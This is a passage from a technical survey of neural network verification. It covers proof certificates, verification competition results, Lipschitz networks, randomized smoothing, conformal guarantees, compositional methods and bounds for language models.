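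The benchmark's designers warn that this version may fail to reveal unsound verifiers, because they filtered out the images on which an attack succeeded. A program that answered "holds" every time would probably score close to 100 percent. Marabou has already given unsound results on these Transformers, as the α,β-CROWN team discovered in 2024. According to Brix and colleagues, the commercial optimiser that Marabou relied on could report that no violation existed where counterexamples were expected.

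ACT's count also affected the other programs' scores, because the competition measures each program against the best one on each benchmark. α,β-CROWN received 61.5 points out of 100 for the Transformers, but would have received 100 without ACT.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but when a verifier reports that none exists, users normally have to trust the verifier, a large program tuned for speed. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes proving such a program correct as close to infeasible. Instead, the verifier can record its reasoning in a certificate that a much simpler program checks.

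For branch and bound, the certificate is a tree. Each branching point records a split, and each leaf contains a short argument that its case has no counterexample. This argument is usually a Farkas vector, a list of coefficients for combining the linear constraints into an obvious contradiction.

For example, take y = ReLU(x) + 1/10 on [−1, 1], with the property y > 0. A counterexample needs y ≤ 0. In the case x ≥ 0, the constraints are

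−x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0, x − y = −1/10.

Adding the constraints with a weight of 1 on each gives 0 ≤ −1/10, which is impossible, so this case contains no counterexample. In the case x ≤ 0, adding y ≤ 0 and −y = −1/10 gives the same contradiction. The certificate consists of one split and five weights.

Real certificates also contain lemmas for ranges that the verifier tightened while it ran. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes each lemma as a pair of bounds, for instance "this neuron's input is at most 0, so its output is at most 0", together with a vector that proves the first bound. The checker goes through the tree and recomputes each combination. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) notes that the checker needs no division, which makes its arithmetic more stable. The format in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*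 (2025) requires the checker to use exact fractions.

If rounding has made one of the arguments invalid, the check fails at that point and warns the user, though the property may still be true. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* suggests passing only the failed case to a slower solver with reliable arithmetic, then inserting that solver's proof into the tree.

Checking one leaf of the search tree takes about as many operations as one backward pass through the network, but exact fractions make each operation slower. The certificate's size is a greater problem because it grows with the number of leaves. The longest drone search described earlier examined about 1.5 billion subproblems, roughly half of them leaves. If each leaf needed 1,000 four-byte weights, the certificate would occupy about 3 terabytes. Better proof formats can shorten many certificates, but probably not all.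 Proving that no counterexample exists is coNP-complete, so if every true property had a short certificate that was quick to check, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

A checked certificate protects against bugs and rounding errors in the verifier. It still covers only the network as defined mathematically, not as it runs in deployment, so it would not reveal the backdoors described by Szász and colleagues. The competition doesn't yet require certificates, though Ladner and colleagues name them as a longer-term goal.

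Published proof formats cover piecewise-linear networks. Marabou's, for instance, supports several piecewise-linear activations, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, but there seems to be no equivalent for sigmoid, tanh or GELU. A certificate for these would also have to prove that each bounding line lies on the correct side of the curve, and the values on the curve are mostly irrational. Fractions can still enclose them. The first eight terms of the series for e⁻¹ add up to 103/280, which is slightly too low, and this proves that

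σ(1) = 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≤ 280/383 ≈ 0.73107.

The true value is about 0.73106. A checker for smooth networks would need such rules for every curved function, and a proof that the rules are correct.

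## Guarantees that reach larger networks by giving up completeness

When a network is too large for branch and bound to finish, its developers can still get a weaker guarantee. Some methods produce only correct proofs but often return "unknown". Others have a small, stated probability of error. Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing also replace the classifier with one that is easier to certify.

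### Bounds without branching

The simplest option is to compute bounds once and stop. Konstantin Kaulen wrote SuperSimple as a baseline of this kind for the 2026 competition. It runs a gradient-based attack, then CROWN, then CROWN with tuned slopes. If the attack fails and the lower bound stays negative, it returns "unknown".

SuperSimple solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, and α,β-CROWN solved 3,164, as Ladner and colleagues report. The difference lies mostly in the proofs. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but completed only 544 proofs to its 1,982. The gap varies widely between benchmarks:

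| Benchmark | Instances | SuperSimple: proved | SuperSimple: counterexamples | α,β-CROWN: proved | α,β-CROWN: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 120 | 29 | 121 | 29 |
| Image classifiers (CORA) | 180 | 21 | 126 | 25 | 127 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 186 | 54 | 38 | 139 | 47 |
| Taxiing controller (LinearizeNN) | 60 | 14 | 1 | 59 | 1 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 0 | 11 | 27 | 11 |

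Splitting works best when few inputs vary, so omitting it hurts performance a lot on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, and LinearizeNN, which has four. On the malware benchmark, omitting it makes almost no difference, and SuperSimple solved one more instance than Vibecheck. Kaulen wanted to expose benchmarks like this one, which are too easy to distinguish between advanced verifiers.

SuperSimple cannot prove a true property if its bounds are too loose, or disprove a false one if its attack finds no counterexample. It proved no properties on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, but those benchmarks leave out the images that CROWN can verify, so this result is not typical of ordinary images. Its 14 incorrect results, listed earlier, were all on the SAT ReLU benchmark.

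Without a search, the main limit is the graphics-card memory that the bounds need, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out.

### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving its input by a distance r never moves its output by more than Kr. Distance here usually means Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose a classifier's list of scores has constant K, and the top class leads by m. An input change of length r moves the list by at most Kr, so the difference between two scores changes by at most √2 · Kr. The answer therefore stays the same as long as

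r < m/(√2 · K).

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, states a theorem of this kind for other distance measures. With K = 1 and a lead of 1, the certified radius is about 0.71. Once K is known, computing the certificate takes only one run of the network, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such methods.

Every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has a Lipschitz constant. But simple estimates of this constant are usually far too high because they multiply the constants of successive layers. Sixteen layers with a constant of 3 each give an estimate of 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, so a lead of 1 certifies a radius of only 0.00000002.

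Designers therefore build networks in which no layer can increase distances. An orthogonal matrix, for example, rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. Taking the absolute values of two numbers never increases the distance between them. ReLU doesn't either, but it maps all negative numbers to 0, which erases differences that could have given the right class a larger lead.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to ImageNet classifiers with one to two billion parameters, at least seven times as many as VGG-16. These networks combine orthogonal matrices with a variant of the absolute value, and shift parts of the image instead of using convolutions. At a radius of 1, the paper reports certified accuracy up to 8 percent higher than earlier Lipschitz networks achieved.

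A Euclidean radius of 1 is not directly comparable with the pixel boxes in earlier sections. If all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 photograph change by 1/255, the image moves a Euclidean distance of √150,528/255, or about 1.52. A certificate for radius 1 therefore doesn't cover the whole box of changes up to 1/255 per value, but it does cover changing one colour value from 0 to 1, which the box excludes.

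This method gives an existing classifier a useful certificate only if someone can find a small enough K for it. A small certified radius also doesn't prove that an image is easy to attack, because K limits how fast the scores can change anywhere, and they may change much more slowly around that image.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier f, however large, because it only needs to run f. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and returns the class that f gives most often to the noisy images. The guarantee applies to this new, smoothed classifier.

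Suppose f answers A on a share p of the noisy copies of an image x, with p above 1/2. Now an attacker moves x by δ, a change of length r. At each point z, the density of noisy copies changes by the factor

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − r²/(2σ²) ),

which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The share of A falls most if f answers A exactly where this factor is smallest, which is on one side of a plane perpendicular to δ. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The plane must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x for that side to contain a share p of the noisy copies. After the attack, the share of A is therefore at least

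Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This stays above 1/2, so the smoothed classifier still answers A, as long as

r < σΦ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 1.16. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a slightly stronger version that also uses q, the share of the second most common class, and gives the radius (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

Nobody knows p exactly, so the program estimates a lower limit from samples. If all n samples give A, then p is at least 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9 percent confidence. This limits the certified radius to 3.2σ with 10,000 samples and 3.8σ with 100,000. For σ = 0.25, both limits are below 1. At this noise level, the best method in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) certified 96.9 percent of handwritten digits at a radius of 0.75 and none at 1.00. More noise raises the limit but makes the images harder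 to classify.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 49 percent of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 in 2019. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71 percent in 2022 by removing the noise with a ready-made diffusion model before applying an ordinary classifier. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a photograph, shifts each color value by only a third of a brightness level. Covering every change of up to one level per value would take about three times that radius.

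The number of neurons affects the total computing time only through the time each run takes. If a network processes 1,000 images per second, 100,000 noisy copies take 100 seconds per photograph. Researchers therefore often test small samples of ImageNet, and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used 250 photographs. Its experiments also compared classifying one denoised version of each noisy copy with taking a vote among five. Voting raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on unaltered images, possibly because it helps with easy images and hurts with hard ones. If each version is independently right 80 percent of the time, a majority of five is right 94 percent of the time, but at 40 percent the majority is right only 32 percent of the time.

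The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, and the original classifier f may still fail after a tiny change to its input. Anyone who relies on the certificate must therefore use the smoothed classifier in practice, running f many times for each answer. At 99.9 percent confidence per image, up to 50 of 50,000 certificates could be wrong on average.

Smoothing also extends beyond norm balls if the program adds noise to the parameters of a transformation instead of the pixels. Suppose a program rotates an image by random angles with a standard deviation of 10°, and the classifier is right on 99 percent of the results. If rotating by one angle and then another equals rotating by their sum, the same formula certifies rotations of up to about 23° in either direction. Rounding to a pixel grid makes this equality slightly inexact, so a rigorous certificate has to allow for the interpolation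 error. Researchers have developed versions for a wider family of image transformations and for networks that label every pixel. Hanjiang Hu's group, which also contributed the MetaRoom benchmark, developed a version for camera motion.

### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods use samples to estimate where a network's outputs usually fall. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) describes the simplest version, which runs the network on random allowed inputs, sorts the resulting error scores and uses one of the largest to set the size of a box around the outputs.

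The verifier NNV uses a refined version, which *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes. NNV trains a simpler model to imitate the network, then measures the difference between the two on a separate calibration sample. It enlarges the simpler model's set of possible outputs to allow for this difference. If the enlarged set contains no bad output, NNV reports that the property holds. With at least 99.9 percent confidence, the enlarged set contains the network's output for at least 99.9 percent of new inputs drawn in the same way.

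This takes 9,230 calibration samples per property, a number that matches a rule of using the second-largest error. The rule fails only if at most one sample comes from the 0.1 percent of inputs with the largest errors. The probability of that is

0.999⁹²³⁰ + 9230 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹²²⁹ ≈ 0.001.

Tumlin and colleagues tested three of the 72 properties in the competition's reduced YOLO benchmark. The program reported that all three hold, taking 111 to 132 seconds for each. This doesn't show that the method can handle problems that complete verifiers can't, because α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 properties in the 2026 competition. Large networks that segment lung X-rays are a better example, since exact methods can't handle their output of one label per pixel.

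The guarantee covers random inputs, which can be very different from the worst case. The YOLO network has 52 × 52 × 3 = 8,112 inputs. Suppose a network of this size computes

h = 1000 − (u₁ + u₂ + … + u₈₁₁₂),

where each u is a pixel change between −1 and 1. If the changes are random and uniform, their sum has a standard deviation of 52, so a violation would be more than 19 standard deviations from the average. Random sampling would practically never find one. An attacker who sets every u to 1 gets h = −7112. A conformal guarantee is therefore suitable for random sensor noise but not for deliberate attacks. NNV also searches for violations at random, but this wouldn't help here, whereas a gradient-based attack would succeed at once.

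### Contracts between parts

Engineers often verify a large system by dividing it into parts and stating what each part must guarantee to the others. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) applies this approach, called assume-guarantee reasoning, to systems that contain neural networks. If one part satisfies a property P whenever an assumption A holds, and the rest of the system guarantees A, then the whole system satisfies P.

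The same idea can divide a single network. Let the first half compute y from the input, and let the second half compute h from y. The verifier chooses a set A and proves two statements:

- every allowed input gives a y in A,
- h is positive for every y in A.

Each proof needs only half the network in memory. But A may contain values of y that no input produces, so a failure in the second proof doesn't refute the property. In the earlier example, y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The property y₁ + y₂ < 3 is true because the sum is 2x₁, which is at most 2. If A is the box in which both values lie between −2 and 2, the second proof fails because A contains a point where the sum is 4. Adding y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 to the contract fixes this, but someone has to find that inequality. The 2018 paper describes finding suitable assumptions as the main challenge. NeuralSAT's developers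 have since applied assume-guarantee reasoning to the verification of neural networks themselves.

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) works at the level of a whole machine and states the contract in a language called Vehicle. Vehicle translates one specification into a training objective for the network, queries for Marabou, and code for proving properties of the rest of the machine in a proof assistant. The network can then be verified separately from its physical surroundings, but verifying the network itself is no easier.

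### Language models

A language model with a limit on input length has finitely many possible inputs, but far too many to test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that only runs the model would have to try every text in the worst case. It therefore recommends sets of texts that a short rule, such as a regular expression, can describe.

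The paper also argues against Lipschitz limits for language models. These limits are based on distances between embeddings rather than differences between texts, and they become very loose over many layers. Enforcing them also prevents attention from concentrating sharply on one token, which some tasks require.

Other work encloses the model's internal values in simple sets. Such a family of sets is called an abstract domain, and a box is the simplest example. A zonotope is a more precise one. It consists of all points

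c + β₁g₁ + … + β_k g_k, with every β between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and each g is a direction. Weighted sums turn one zonotope exactly into another, so values that depend on the same β can still cancel. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which uses the verifier CORA on language models, describes how it encloses each nonlinear function in a linear approximation plus an error interval. NeuralSAT's developers proposed ZonoGPT, an abstract domain for large GPT models, in September 2026.

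*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applied zonotope-like sets to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers. It tests whether findings about how attention heads behave on one text still hold when the input changes slightly. The experiments covered the first two layers, with 480 queries per layer (five texts, eight token positions and 12 heads). Reaching the second layer took 6,144 backward passes for each text. To save memory, the program kept the 128 largest directions per token and merged the rest. Linear bound propagation had beaten plain intervals on small models but did worse than them on GPT-2. The tests also included the second layer of GPT-2 medium. All these guarantees concern individual attention heads in early layers, not the text that the model produces.

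Long texts are another difficulty. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested four kinds of sequence model on 50 documents. It used intervals to compute a certified radius, meaning how much one token's embedding could change and still be provably safe, at different distances from the end of a document. For GRU and LSTM, two older recurrent designs, the typical radius was at least a thousand times smaller 128 tokens from the end than at the last token. For Mamba and a model of the S4D type, the typical radius 1,024 tokens from the end was still at least a tenth of that at the last token.

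The way each model updates its memory explains much of this difference. Mamba and the S4D-type model multiply each number in memory by its own non-negative factor and then add a term to the result. If the factor is fixed, this maps the ends of an interval exactly to the ends of the new one. In a GRU or LSTM, the numbers affect each other and also control the factors, so intervals lose precision at every step. Zonotopes did not solve the problem. At 1,024 tokens, they kept a tenth of the original radius on none of the GRU documents and 24 percent of the LSTM documents, and they took 19 times as long as intervals for the GRU and 35 times as long for the LSTM.

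### Whether a complete verdict is worth its cost

One view is that complete verification is worth the computation only for small networks in safety-critical systems, such as ACAS Xu. Three programs solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances in 2026. On larger networks, a complete verifier often reaches its time limit, and a timeout is no more useful than an answer of "unknown". Even on small networks, an incomplete method can prove more properties within a fixed time. Tumlin and colleagues compared NNV's exact and approximate modes on 20 ACAS Xu problems, with a 15-minute limit for each. Both modes found three counterexamples. The exact mode proved eight properties and timed out on nine, while the approximate mode proved ten and took less than a second per problem on average.

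One objection to incomplete methods is that a failed proof leaves it unclear whether the network or the method failed. In another experiment, Tumlin and colleagues allowed the weights in one layer of a digit classifier to vary by 0.2 percent. Their method proved that 69 of 100 images kept the right label, but an older method proved this for only 13. The older method had therefore failed on at least 56 images for which the network was safe. A developer who relied on it might have retrained a network that needed no changes. The newer method left 31 images undecided, which a complete verifier could settle if it finished.

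The two approaches are easy to combine, since α,β-CROWN already runs bound propagation first and starts a search only if the bounds fail. In Kaulen's tests of six certifiably trained networks, this left about 5 percent of the queries unresolved. Complete verification is therefore practical on some networks much larger than ACAS Xu, if their training makes them easy to verify.

For networks that verifiers still can't handle, the choice of guarantee depends on whether someone might pick inputs deliberately. Lipschitz certificates and smoothing cover every change within their radius, though smoothing has a small chance of certifying wrongly. Conformal guarantees only limit how often random inputs produce unexpected outputs.
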